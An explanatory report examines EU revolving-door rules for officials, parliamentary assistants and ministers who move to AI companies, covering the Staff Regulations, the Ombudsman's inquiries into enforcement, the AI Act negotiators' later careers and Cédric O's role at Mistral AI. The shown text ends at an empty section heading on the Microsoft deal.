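# The revolving door between EU institutions and AI companies

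## What is the revolving door, and which EU rules govern it?

The revolving door is the movement of people, in either direction, between public office and private employers with an interest in that office's work. The typical Brussels case is an official who leaves the European Commission, the EU's executive, for a company that the Commission regulates. The term also covers a former member of the European Parliament who joins a lobbying firm, or a company lobbyist who takes a public post. Since about 2020, the employers have included companies that build general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots). These companies include AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and large technology firms such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. In the same years, the EU wrote, adopted and began to revise the AI Act, its law on artificial intelligence.

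*Rules on 'revolving doors' in the EU* (Kotanidis, 2024), a study for Parliament's research service, distinguishes two things an employer gains by hiring a former official: connections with people in government and expertise in how government works. A rule can forbid a former official to call her old colleagues, who would notice if she broke it, but it can't remove her knowledge of how they think. *From Facebook friends to lobby consultants* (2020), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, raised this problem in the case of Aura Salla, who had gone from the Commission to Facebook. The Commission's conditions barred her from lobbying former colleagues, but she could still advise the company on whom to lobby and when.

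Another worry is that an official who hopes to work for a company may treat it gently while still in post. Outsiders who learn of the new job will also wonder about her earlier decisions, even if she did nothing wrong. *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024), written for the German watchdog LobbyControl, also argues that rich companies and associations can afford to hire insiders, which widens their existing advantage over public-interest groups.

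The case for allowing moves between EU institutions and companies starts with Article 15 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to choose an occupation. Any restriction therefore has to be necessary and proportionate. In *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026), the European Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates maladministration in EU institutions and makes non-binding recommendations, accepted that restrictions can also put off mobile professionals in law, finance and technology, whom the EU needs to recruit. Many of them work on temporary contracts and will have to find another job when those contracts end.

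People who knew the AI Act negotiations equally well had different employers, and very different rules apply to them when they leave those jobs. The Commission drafted the law, largely in its digital department, and proposed it in April 2021. In Parliament, rapporteurs (the members who lead work on a proposed law) steered the amendments with help from accredited parliamentary assistants, whom Parliament employs to work for one of its members. The member states negotiated through attachés, national officials posted to their country's representation in Brussels. The three sides reached a political agreement in December 2023 and adopted the law in 2024. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening parts of the law in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

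### The Staff Regulations, from recruitment to departure

Commission officials work under the Staff Regulations, the EU law that sets the duties of the EU's civil servants, including duties that continue after they leave. The current text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission's *Commission Decision on outside activities and assignments* (2018) sets out the detailed rules, which apply to temporary and contract staff as well as permanent officials.

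Under Article 11, candidates must declare any actual or potential conflict of interest on a form before they start work. The form goes to the appointing authority, which is the part of an institution that decides on its staff's appointments, outside activities and later jobs. The authority must examine the declaration and take any conflict into account in a reasoned opinion. It can then, for instance, keep the recruit off a particular matter. The article doesn't set a period during which a recruit from a company must stay off that company's files, so the authority decides this case by case. Once in post, officials who have to deal with a matter that touches their own interests must report this immediately under Article 11a. They also may not hold a stake in a company under their institution's authority if the stake could impair their independence.

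Articles 12b and 40 govern leave on personal grounds, which is unpaid and preserves an official's right to return. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission manages ‘revolving door’ moves* (2022), the Commission grants this leave for a year at a time, up to twelve years in total. Someone on leave is still an official, so she needs permission to work elsewhere. She must apply two months ahead, the permission lasts at most twelve months, and every renewal or change of job requires a new application. Article 40(1a) prohibits work that involves lobbying or advocacy towards her own institution and could create a conflict with its interests. When she returns, the Article 11 check applies again.

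Article 16 applies when an official leaves for good. For two years, she must tell her old institution about any job, paid or unpaid, before she takes it. The 2018 decision sets the notice at 30 working days. The institution has the same time to answer, and if it doesn't, it is taken to have consented. The appointing authority can forbid the job or attach conditions only if it finds that the job relates to her work during her last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests. According to the Ombudsman's summary of EU case law, it is enough that people could perceive a conflict.

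The institution must also, in principle, forbid former senior officials to lobby its staff for twelve months after they leave on matters they were responsible for in their last three years of service. This rule covers directors and directors-general, but not heads of unit, who manage much of the detailed work on legislation. Unless the appointing authority adds further conditions, the ban does not stop a former Commission director from lobbying Parliament or a national government, or from planning strategy for colleagues who lobby the Commission.

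Some duties have no end date. A former official must behave with integrity and discretion when accepting appointments or benefits, and Article 17 bars her from disclosing non-public information from her work without authorisation. If she breaks the rules, the institution can open disciplinary proceedings even after she has left. Penalties range from a warning to, in some cases, a loss of pension rights.

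### A worked example

In an invented case, a policy officer in the Commission's digital department has spent three years on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and an AI company offers her a job on its Brussels policy team. She does not want to resign yet, so she asks for leave on personal grounds. Her director-general decides on the leave. She needs separate permission to take the job, and the Commission's human resources department must agree to it. She also has to sign a declaration that she complied with the conflict-of-interest rules while negotiating with the company.

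The Commission should refuse. The job involves lobbying the Commission, which regulates the company through the AI Office, and Article 40(1a) leaves no discretion in such a case. Suppose the company then offers her a research post with no contact with EU institutions. The appointing authority may permit the work with conditions, for example that she stay away from the AI Act, or refuse it because of a potential conflict. The Commission has become stricter since 2021, and a follow-up by the European Ombudsman reports that staff on unpaid leave may no longer take jobs in areas with a risk of conflict, so the Commission might well refuse the research post too.

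So she resigns and accepts the original offer. Article 16 now applies instead of Article 40. She notifies the Commission 30 working days before her start date. Human resources asks her old department for a description of her tasks and her superior's opinion on the conflict, then drafts a decision and consults the Secretariat-General and the Legal Service. The draft also goes to the Joint Committee, which has seven members chosen by management and seven by staff representatives. If the draft contains restrictions or a refusal, she can comment on it first.

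The job is clearly related to her work in her last three years of service, and the appointing authority could forbid it for up to two years. Judging by past practice, it would more probably approve the job, bar her from the files she handled and forbid professional contact with former colleagues for a set period. Because she was never a director, the automatic lobbying ban does not apply, and her case would not appear in the Commission's annual report on departures, which covers only senior officials. The Commission had to refuse the job while she was on leave, but it may allow it once she resigns and gives up her right to return.

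### Politicians, assistants, advisers and national officials

| Who | How long | What the rules restrict | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission officials, temporary and contract staff | Two years; for directors and above, also a twelve-month lobbying ban | Jobs linked to the last three years' work that could create a conflict | Appointing authority | Disciplinary, up to loss of pension rights |
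| Accredited parliamentary assistants | Two years | The same kind of job | Parliament, as employer | Disciplinary |
| Members of Parliament | Six months | Lobbying Parliament | Parliament | No penalty on any member under the conduct rules by April 2024 |
| Commissioners | Two years; three for the President | New jobs, and lobbying on their old portfolio | The Commission, with advice from an ethics committee | The Court of Justice can withdraw pension rights |
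| Special advisers | Term of appointment | Outside activities that conflict with the advice they give | The commissioner who appoints them | None in the 2018 decision, which excludes them |
| National ministers and attachés | Varies by country | Varies by country | National authorities | Varies by country |

Accredited parliamentary assistants come under the Conditions of Employment of Other Servants, which apply Article 16 of the Staff Regulations to them by analogy. Their jobs depend on their member keeping a seat, so an election can leave many of them looking for work at once. An assistant who drafted a rapporteur's amendments may know as much about a law as the official who wrote the first version, but assistants do not count as senior officials, and no automatic lobbying ban applies to them.

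Members of Parliament face the shortest restriction, which Kotanidis gives as six months, compared with two years for commissioners and three for the Commission's President. The Commission's periods used to be shorter. José Manuel Barroso, its President until 2014, joined the bank Goldman Sachs just after his 18-month cooling-off period ended. An ethics committee found no breach of EU law, and the Commission revised its code of conduct in 2018. Enforcement looks even weaker in Parliament. Katzemich and colleagues found that, as of April 2024, Parliament had never sanctioned a member for breaking its conduct rules on integrity and transparency.

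Special advisers, outsiders who counsel a commissioner, often keep other jobs during their appointment. According to a meeting report by the European Ombudsman (2021), the adviser signs a list of activities and a sworn statement that there is no conflict of interest, human resources reviews the list, and the commissioner vouches for the appointment. The procedure covers only conflicts during the appointment. Four civil society organisations have complained about how the Commission applied these rules to its special envoy for industrial AI (European Ombudsman, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*, 2026).

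The rules for ministers and attachés depend on their country. The Danish newspaper B.T., in *EU* (2026), reported in July that the Commission's annual rule-of-law review had again found that Denmark has no rules on ministers who move into business. France, by contrast, has an authority, HATVP, that checks the interests and later jobs of ministers and senior officials. It reviews moves into the private sector during the three years after public office and can declare them incompatible or attach reservations, as it did for Cédric O, the former digital minister who co-founded Mistral AI. HATVP's *Summary of the 2025 Activity Report* records 641 opinions on moves between the public and private sectors in 2025. HATVP attached reservations in 76.7 per cent of its opinions and found incompatibility in 3 per cent. After negotiating the AI Act, an attaché from one member state may thus face an outside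 review, while a colleague from another may face much less scrutiny.

### How the Commission applies its rules

The best evidence on the Commission comes from an inquiry that Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, opened in February 2021 and closed on 16 May 2022. Her team read 100 decisions from 2019 to 2021. Eighty dealt with jobs after leaving the Commission and twenty with work during unpaid leave. The Commission had refused two requests, one of each kind. The sample leaned towards senior and mid-level managers and included the digital department.

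That is a refusal rate of 2 per cent, in a sample that the Ombudsman chose partly for its risks. The rate across the whole Commission was lower. The Ombudsman reports that the Commission refused three post-service jobs in 2019 and approved 363, a refusal rate of about 0.8 per cent, and that it made ten refusals over the three years. The EU's agencies, most of which copy the Commission's approach, refuse almost as rarely. In the 2026 inquiry, the Ombudsman inspected 34 notifications by former agency staff, about half of them for private-sector jobs, and found one refusal.

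O'Reilly found no maladministration in 2022 and credited the Commission with real improvements since her previous inquiry, but she objected to approvals with conditions that nobody could check. In one file, a senior manager started a new job three and a half months after leaving, although the job was directly linked to the manager's previous work and the Commission would have had difficulty verifying compliance. The Commission asked former staff to tell new employers about their restrictions but did not require proof. It also checked renewals of permission for staff on leave less closely than first requests. The annual reports, which the Commission itself counted among the tools of public scrutiny, came too late. All nine published decisions that her team had inspected were more than a year old when they appeared.

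She suggested that the Commission temporarily forbid a job when it cannot monitor or enforce the restrictions that would make the move safe. She also said it should at least demand evidence that the new employer knows about any conditions, and should publish decisions on senior staff soon after taking them. Her hypothetical examples of moves that might warrant a temporary ban included a director for derivatives policy who wants to run a trade association for companies with interests in derivatives. A similar example could involve a director for AI policy and a trade association for AI companies.

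In its reply, the Commission rejects the idea that the refusal rate proves it is lax. It says most requests raise no conflict, because people leave for universities, public administrations or think tanks, and that most requests come from temporary and contract staff whose contracts have ended. According to the Commission, staff who expect a refusal usually withdraw their request after informal advice or never submit one. It adds that a ban must hold up in court against the right to work. The Commission bases its relations with former staff on trust, follows press reports and complaints, and argues that it lacks the resources to police every restriction. It declines to make approval depend on a promise from the new employer because it doubts that it can impose duties on a third party. It does offer to consider periodic reports from former staff in sensitive cases, and it promises to publish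 its annual reports earlier.

The Commission has a fair point about the numbers, because a refusal rate that combines lecturers and lobbyists is a poor measure of how often it refuses lobbyists. The withdrawn requests are harder to assess, because the statistics leave them out and outsiders have to rely on the Commission's account. The argument from trust does not address the Ombudsman's complaint, which was about conditions that a former official could break without anyone noticing.

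### Who checks the institutions?

The Commission can also cite the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, which concluded in a 2019 special report that the institutions it examined had largely adequate ethical frameworks. Alemanno (2026), in *The EU’s Blind Spot on Staff Ethics*, explains that this offers limited reassurance because the auditors reviewed the rules and procedures but did not test how the institutions implemented them. The auditors also found weaknesses in guidance and verification. Nearly seven in ten staff members knew little or nothing about how to report an ethics breach, and only about a third believed that the institutions protected those who did.

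In May 2024, eight EU institutions and bodies signed an agreement to create the Interinstitutional Body for Ethical Standards, which was to write common minimum standards with the help of five independent experts. Parliament had wanted it to cover staff as well as politicians, but the Commission objected that the Staff Regulations already give the whole EU civil service identical rules. The final agreement covers only members of the institutions, such as commissioners and members of Parliament. The body cannot investigate individuals or demand sanctions.

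The EU ethics body has not met. Parliament had said it first needed to change its internal rules, but in May 2025 the centre-right European People's Party and three groups to its right voted the changes down. Alemanno (2026), in *The EU Ethics Body is the next victim of Europe's New Right*, blames these four groups. By November 2026 every other participating institution had approved the five experts. Lóránt Vincze, the European People's Party's lead on the file, says the body cannot be revived. Alemanno, a law professor, is not neutral here, because he drafted the Greens' 2020 blueprint for such a body, modelled on HATVP.

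In response to the Commission's defence, Alemanno argues that identical rules do not amount to independent oversight. He says the staff regime is comprehensive on paper, but that the institution that employed the official also applies the rules to her, with little outside scrutiny. He considers the problem most acute when officials take leave to work for private employers connected with their former responsibilities. The Commission has moved further on that point than on any other, having tightened its practice in 2021. His wider argument about independence holds up better. The Ombudsman reviews cases from outside, but she sees only samples, years later, and cannot overrule anyone. HATVP, by contrast, gives its opinion on a move without being the official's employer.

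Alemanno cites a 2026 Commission report confirming that the legislation has not changed since the 2014 reform. According to Encompass' *Reforming the European Commission’s civil service as a case of institutional adaptation*, the Commission is due to present a broad review of its administration by the end of 2026, intended to make the institution more agile and responsive.

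## Which former officials and assistants have gone to work for AI companies?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The revolving door* found that 79 per cent of the people Google has accredited as lobbyists at the European Parliament, and 71 per cent of Meta's, had previously worked for an EU or national public body. The two watchdogs counted anyone who had worked for such a body for at least two months, including interns. They took the names in September 2022 from LobbyFacts, a database that tracks who has held Parliament lobby passes since 2012. In 13 cases the person joined the company within two years of leaving public office, and some held a company pass within a few months.

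A two-month threshold includes many people whom few would call insiders. Someone who spent a summer as a ministry intern fifteen years ago counts the same as a Commission official who resigned last month. Olga Nowicka became OpenAI's EU policy lead in December 2023. The Org's *Olga Nowicka*, an online career listing, includes a 2016 traineeship in the Commission's trade department, followed by seven years at Microsoft, a business association and the software company Workday. The watchdogs would have counted her as a former public employee if she had held a Parliament pass for Google or Meta and the traineeship had lasted two months.

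The 13 quick moves are a better guide to possible conflicts of interest, but the watchdogs do not give the total number of lobbyists, so a rate cannot be calculated. Some of the 13 may also have come from national ministries, which the Staff Regulations do not cover. The percentages combine current pass-holders with everyone who held a pass in earlier years, so they do not describe either company's team at any one time. Meta's total was probably small, since it had two passes in 2012, ten in 2018 and about six from 2019. If it had employed 21 pass-holders in all, 15 former public employees would make up 71 per cent, or 57 per cent if three who had only been interns were not counted as public employees.

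The method also misses people. *Deep Pockets, Open Doors* (Kergueno, Aiossa and colleagues, 2021), a report for Transparency International EU, had already found that three of the five Facebook employees who then held Parliament passes had worked in EU institutions until just before they joined the company. The report warned that the true number could be higher, because companies have to publish the names of only those lobbyists who hold a pass. A former official who plans strategy from the company's office doesn't need a pass, so the company doesn't have to name them.

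Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports a 2025 analysis in which the same two watchdogs estimated that 890 full-time lobbyists were working on technology policy in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023. Only 437 held passes, so a study of pass-holders would leave out about half of the lobbyists. Digital Watch doesn't give a figure for how many had worked in public office, so the 2022 count is still the best available, though it predates ChatGPT and doesn't cover Microsoft or any AI laboratory.

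### Nicholas Banasevic, from the Commission to Microsoft

Among named officials, the best-known case is Aura Salla, who moved from the Commission to Facebook in 2020. *Private and public office*, a Euronews article by Armangau and Vasques, reports that Nicholas Banasevic, an antitrust official in the Commission's competition department, left for a law firm around the time of the Ombudsman's 2022 inquiry. In 2024 he became Microsoft's corporate vice-president and head of competition and regulation for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

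A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that Banasevic remained under certain restrictions indefinitely. The spokesperson cited the duties of confidentiality and discretion, and a ban on former staff working on legal cases they handled in office, including appeals before the European courts. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that Banasevic was breaking any of the Commission's exit rules.

No published evidence contradicts Microsoft. However, every restriction the spokesperson listed has no end date, and neither reply mentions an authorisation for the Microsoft job. Banasevic may not have needed one, because he had left the Commission roughly two years earlier and the notification period may have been over. A former official who spends two years at a law firm can then join a technology company without asking the Commission, though there is no sign that Banasevic planned his career around this.

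The permanent bar also applies only to particular cases. A former antitrust official who respects it can still advise a company on a new investigation, and knows how the department tends to build one. Law firms openly value such experience. When Paul, Weiss hired Henrik Mørch, a director in the competition department who had spent thirty years at the Commission, the firm said his experience of merger cases would benefit its clients. O'Reilly, who was still Ombudsman, wrote to the Commission about the move in May 2024 and warned that revolving-door cases can have a "corrosive effect" on public trust.

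Alexandra Geese, a Green member of Parliament who negotiated the EU's law on online platforms, cited Banasevic as an example of the dangers she sees in such moves. Max Bank of LobbyControl said stronger enforcement was needed because of the many departures from the competition department. Adam Chalmers, a political scientist at the University of Edinburgh, was much less worried and told Euronews that "90% of revolving doors is quite harmless and boring". He gave no data for the figure, but it is plausible if it covers every move between the public and private sectors. The figure is less reassuring when an antitrust official takes charge of competition policy at a company that the Commission has investigated.

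Banasevic's field was competition law, and Armangau and Vasques do not connect him with the AI Act. His case shows how the rules work when an official joins a company that builds AI. One has to trace the careers of the Act's negotiators to learn whether they have also joined such companies.

### Where the AI Act's negotiators went

Four people who worked on AI policy in the Commission or Parliament while the AI Act was being developed have public profiles detailed enough to trace their careers. None of those profiles lists a job at an AI company.

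Gabriele Mazzini was the lead author of the Commission's proposal. According to *Gabriele Mazzini*, a profile by the consultancy EY, he spent seven years on technology policy at the Commission and is now a research associate at the MIT Media Lab. He also lectures and advises on AI governance around the world. The profile does not name any clients, and his advisory work could be for companies as well as governments.

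Parliament's two rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Their closest aides handled much of the detailed bargaining. Dan Nechita, Tudorache's head of cabinet, led or co-led the technical negotiations for Parliament. He then became EU director of the Transatlantic Policy Network, according to *Dan-Flaviu Nechita*, a profile by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The network is not an AI company. It would still be relevant here if AI companies helped fund it, but the profile does not list its funders.

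Laura Caroli worked for Benifei for ten years and co-led the technical negotiations on the Act. Tech Policy Press' *Laura Caroli* lists her next post as senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. She was still there in August 2025, when she interviewed Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, at a public event (CSIS transcript, *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli*, 2025). She had left by the time of Bracy's *Former AI Act negotiator Laura Caroli on the proposed EU Digital Omnibus*, an article about the changes the Commission proposed that November. None of these sources gives her next employer.

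Neither Nechita's profile nor Caroli's mentions a decision by Parliament on the new job. If they were accredited parliamentary assistants, the two-year notification rule applied to them. A think tank post would rarely raise the same conflict as one on a company's lobbying team, so approval would be unsurprising, but there is no public record of approval or refusal.

Kai Zenner has stayed in Parliament. He advised Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who opposed some of the rapporteurs' stricter ideas for general-purpose AI, and the page *Kai Zenner* in European Forum Alpbach's 2026 conference programme still lists him as Voss's head of office. He is also a fellow at a university think tank in Munich. Experience of the AI Act is valuable inside Parliament too, especially now that the EU is revising the law.

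In December 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a recent departure from the AI Office would lead to further changes in its leadership. The person and their next employer have not been identified, so the departure is not evidence of a move to industry. Officials also retire, change departments and return to national governments.

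A limited search of news reports and web pages about OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Office found no official or assistant who worked on the AI Act and then joined either company. The search did not cover Mistral AI, attachés or the lists of people who hold Parliament passes. A thorough search would start with those lists.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such move has happened. Mazzini, Nechita, Caroli and Zenner are easy to follow because they speak at conferences. A policy officer who drafted one chapter of the AI Act, or an attaché who negotiated it for a small member state, could join a company without press coverage.

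### Who represents the AI laboratories in Europe?

The known members of OpenAI's European policy team came mostly from other technology companies. Sandro Gianella, who leads the team's work in Europe, built up the payments company Stripe's policy department for the region and worked on technology regulation at Google, according to Slush, a start-up conference where he spoke. Before Olga Nowicka took charge of EU policy, she worked on AI and data at companies including Microsoft and Workday, according to ZEW's *Bio of Olga Nowicka*. The profiles of two other colleagues list no earlier jobs. AIDAQ's *Martin Signoux* introduces him as OpenAI's AI policy lead for Europe, and Choose Paris Region's *OpenAI Sets Foot in Paris Region* is an interview with Julie Lavet, who heads relations with EU member states.

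Mistral AI's head of public affairs also comes from business. *Audrey Herblin-Stoop*, a profile on the OECD's AI policy website, lists her earlier jobs, first at the French employers' confederation, then at an advertising agency, and then at Twitter, where she ran public policy for France and Russia for seven years. She then worked for the betting company Betclic and joined Mistral in February 2024, just after negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Cédric O, Mistral's best-known link to government, came to the company as a co-founder, not through its policy team.

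Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, Liam Booth-Smith, came from the British government. He was chief of staff to Rishi Sunak when Sunak was prime minister, and he sits in the House of Lords, according to DLD's *Liam Booth-Smith*. OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Matt Clifford announced that he would step down as chair of the British research agency ARIA after joining Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*. The EU's cooling-off rules do not apply to any of the three.

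These profiles are too few to establish the make-up of whole teams, but they suggest one reason why former officials might be scarce at the laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic arrived in Brussels late, when Google, Meta and Microsoft already employed many people who knew EU technology policy and could change jobs at once. OpenAI has kept recruiting from other technology companies. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google for its operations around the world.

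If around three-quarters of Google's and Meta's Parliament lobbyists once worked in the public sector, an AI lab that hires from those companies will sometimes recruit a former civil servant. By then the two-year notification period will often have passed, and the recruit will look like an ordinary industry hire. Some of these lobbyists will have had only a short public-sector traineeship, as Nowicka did. Identifying the former officials would require full career histories, with dates, for everyone on the lab's team.

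### What a former insider brings

In its job advertisement *External Affairs, Brussels*, Anthropic asks for at least five years' work on EU digital policy and calls experience in the EU institutions or Brussels policy circles "desirable". The successful candidate would help the company deal with the Commission and Parliament, analyse proposals, build relationships with "key policy and political partners" and support the sales team where appropriate. A candidate from a think tank or another company could also offer the expertise and connections Anthropic wants.

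The largest companies have not found it very hard to get meetings with EU officials. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry and trade associations. Google alone had ten with commissioners and their offices. Even OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven meetings with members of Parliament that year. A company with this much access gains little from hiring a former official to arrange another meeting with a commissioner. The former official may be more useful for knowing which junior official is drafting the text, or which compromise the negotiators might still reopen.

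Meta's lobbying on the AI Act shows how such knowledge could be used. During the final negotiations, Meta sent member states a 134-page document modelled on the four-column document the negotiators were using. The first three columns contained the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the member states. In the fourth, where the negotiators would have put their draft agreement, Meta put its own wording, with reasons. Whoever designed the document understood how the negotiators worked, but Corporate Europe Observatory does not say who that was, and a good law firm could have produced it without help from any former official.

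The best-known attempt to measure the value of connections separately from expertise comes from the United States, where disclosure rules make it possible to estimate how much revenue each lobbyist brings in. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, studied lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress and compared their revenue before and after their former boss left office. When a senator leaves, a former aide loses a contact in the Senate but knows as much about legislation as before, so a sudden fall in revenue at that point should reflect the value of the connection.

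Revenue fell by 24 per cent when the senator left. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. This is strong evidence that clients were paying for access to particular politicians. But about three-quarters of the revenue remained, which could reflect expertise, other contacts or the loyalty of existing clients.

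The study would be hard to repeat in Brussels because the EU's lobbying register gives each organisation's spending as a range and does not show what individual lobbyists earn from clients. Most of the AI companies' policy staff are also salaried, so they have no client revenue to lose. The closest match to the American aides would be an assistant who joins a lobbying firm while her former member is still in Parliament and holds an important file. The 24 per cent figure is a poor guide for former Commission officials, because their connections are with civil servants, many of whom will keep their jobs whatever the result of the next election.

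## What happened when France's former digital minister co-founded Mistral AI?

Cédric O advised President Emmanuel Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017. From March 2019 to May 2022 he was secretary of state for digital affairs, a junior ministerial post in which he helped to make EU digital law. In April 2023 he co-founded Mistral AI, an AI laboratory, and became its adviser on public affairs. That autumn, France resisted proposed rules in the AI Act that Mistral also opposed.

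In March 2024, the day before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published an investigation with LobbyControl and a French watchdog, the Observatoire des Multinationales. The three groups said O had a conflict of interest and had played an outsized role in shaping France's position. O says his opinions never changed.

### The conditions on his later work

O first wrote to HATVP on 16 May 2022, four days before he left office, and went on to ask for approval to set up a consulting firm. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the authority approved the plan with these conditions:

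| What HATVP prohibited | Until |
|---|---|
| Working for, advising or investing in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or helped take decisions about as a minister | Three years after his last such act |
| Providing services to, or approaching, the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs | 20 May 2025 |
| The same for the ministry for public accounts | 6 July 2023 |
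| Approaching ministers who had served alongside him and were still in office, or former members of his own and certain other ministers' private offices who still held public posts | Three years after he stopped working with each person |

The bans on approaches covered "any approach, including lobbying". The first condition reflects the French criminal code, under which a former minister who breaches it risks three years in prison and a €200,000 fine. This condition seems not to apply to Mistral, which did not exist while O was in office. HATVP used the same reasoning about the consulting firm he was about to create.

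HATVP suggested that O consult it before taking a digital company as a client or buying a stake in one during his first three years out of office. It also reminded him that any new professional activity in that period would need a fresh request. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that HATVP forbade him to own shares in technology companies, which is broader than the actual restriction.

O made further requests to HATVP. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2023-243 du 7 novembre 2023* (2023) approved his seat on the strategic council of a digital training school. HATVP approved two more of his plans in 2024, and all three approvals included similar bans on contact. None of these four opinions mentions Mistral. He may never have asked about Mistral, or he and HATVP may have regarded it as a client of the consulting firm that HATVP had already approved.

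### From minister to co-founder

Cédric O founded the consulting firm Nopeunteo in July 2022 and was its sole shareholder, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. He held his Mistral shares through the firm. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) lists him among Mistral's early advisers and major shareholders. His public affairs role lasted until February 2024, when Mistral's current head of public affairs joined.

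As a minister in 2022, O told a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was willing to accept different rules in the EU and the United States to get it. In the summer of 2023, after joining Mistral, he helped start an open letter against the draft AI Act with Airbus chair René Obermann and investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. About 150 European companies signed the letter, warning that the Act "would jeopardise Europe’s competitiveness and technological sovereignty".

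O defended himself under oath in May 2026, before a National Assembly inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he said his positions had not changed at all. He supports rules on risky uses of AI but objects to rules on the technology itself, and compared this to the law forbidding people to hit others with hammers without regulating hammers. He called the original AI Act proposal very balanced and regretted the delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses. Some of those rules would apply to his new company, which sells educational AI products to parents.

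O's support for rules that would cost his own business money makes the defence more credible. The 2022 remark was also too general to show what he would have thought of duties for general-purpose models, since ChatGPT came out six months after he left office. His dates are less convincing. He told the inquiry that the provisions he objected to appeared in September 2023, but Parliament had adopted its version that June, and his letter attacked the draft Act the same summer. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, pointed out that people speak differently when they represent a company than when they represent the state. O offered to send her his old statements.

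### The fight over general-purpose models

In June 2023, Parliament proposed duties for developers of general-purpose models, including checking how the models affect fundamental rights. The argument for such duties is that a model's biases can carry over into every product built on it, and that even its developers cannot fully predict its behaviour. Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha argued that heavy rules would kill innovation and leave Europe dependent on American and Chinese companies. Aleph Alpha wanted the law to cover only applications, such as a tool for screening job candidates, not the underlying models.

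The French, German and Italian governments adopted much of this argument. In October, their officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards, Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would include general-purpose AI. Parliament and the member states had still not resolved the dispute when they began their last round of talks in December.

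Negotiators reached a deal after 36 hours. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the deal removed most of the binding duties Parliament had wanted. All developers of general-purpose models would have to meet transparency rules, with stricter duties only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. At the time, only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded that amount. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, said it was fine. The member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, according to Gide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

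The companies got only some of what they wanted. The Act regulates models as well as their uses, and in 2026 O was still complaining that a threshold based on computing power made no sense.

### Did O change France's position?

Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* credits O, who ran Mistral's relations with the EU, with a key role in pushing the French government to oppose rules on these models. He had worked for Macron and sat with Mensch on a generative AI committee that Élisabeth Borne set up as prime minister, alongside members from Google, Meta and large French companies. If these connections were decisive, however, France should have been more accommodating than a country whose local AI company had no former minister.

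Germany offers a rough comparison. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In August, Andrulis met the whole cabinet as a guest at a government retreat. In lobbying papers obtained by LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German government adopted this argument. Corporate Europe Observatory's account does not attribute any of this to a former minister. Italy also joined France and Germany, but the account doesn't name an Italian start-up with comparable influence.

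Even in France, companies could reach Macron without Cédric O. Another French AI start-up, Dust, was at the same dinner with the president as Mistral. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the country's top leadership make an announcement based on it the next.

France also had its own reasons to protect Mistral. The public investment bank Bpifrance put undisclosed sums into the company's first two funding rounds, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*, which gave the state a financial as well as a political interest in its success. eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) reports that Mensch told a conference in November 2026 that Macron had been "very helpful", and compared this to the American president promoting American technology. Mensch has an interest in playing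 down personal ties, but his explanation also fits Germany, where the economy ministry wrote in an April 2023 internal memo that it should make itself visible on AI.

The comparison can't rule out that O made a difference. Mistral had only 22 employees, yet it met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after its creation. Having a well-known former minister may have helped it get that meeting sooner. O may also have made France's resistance firmer. But Corporate Europe Observatory cites no meeting at which he asked a French minister to change position, and no French negotiating document that changed after he intervened. The evidence is good enough to conclude that Mistral influenced France, but not that it needed O to do so.

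### The Microsoft deal

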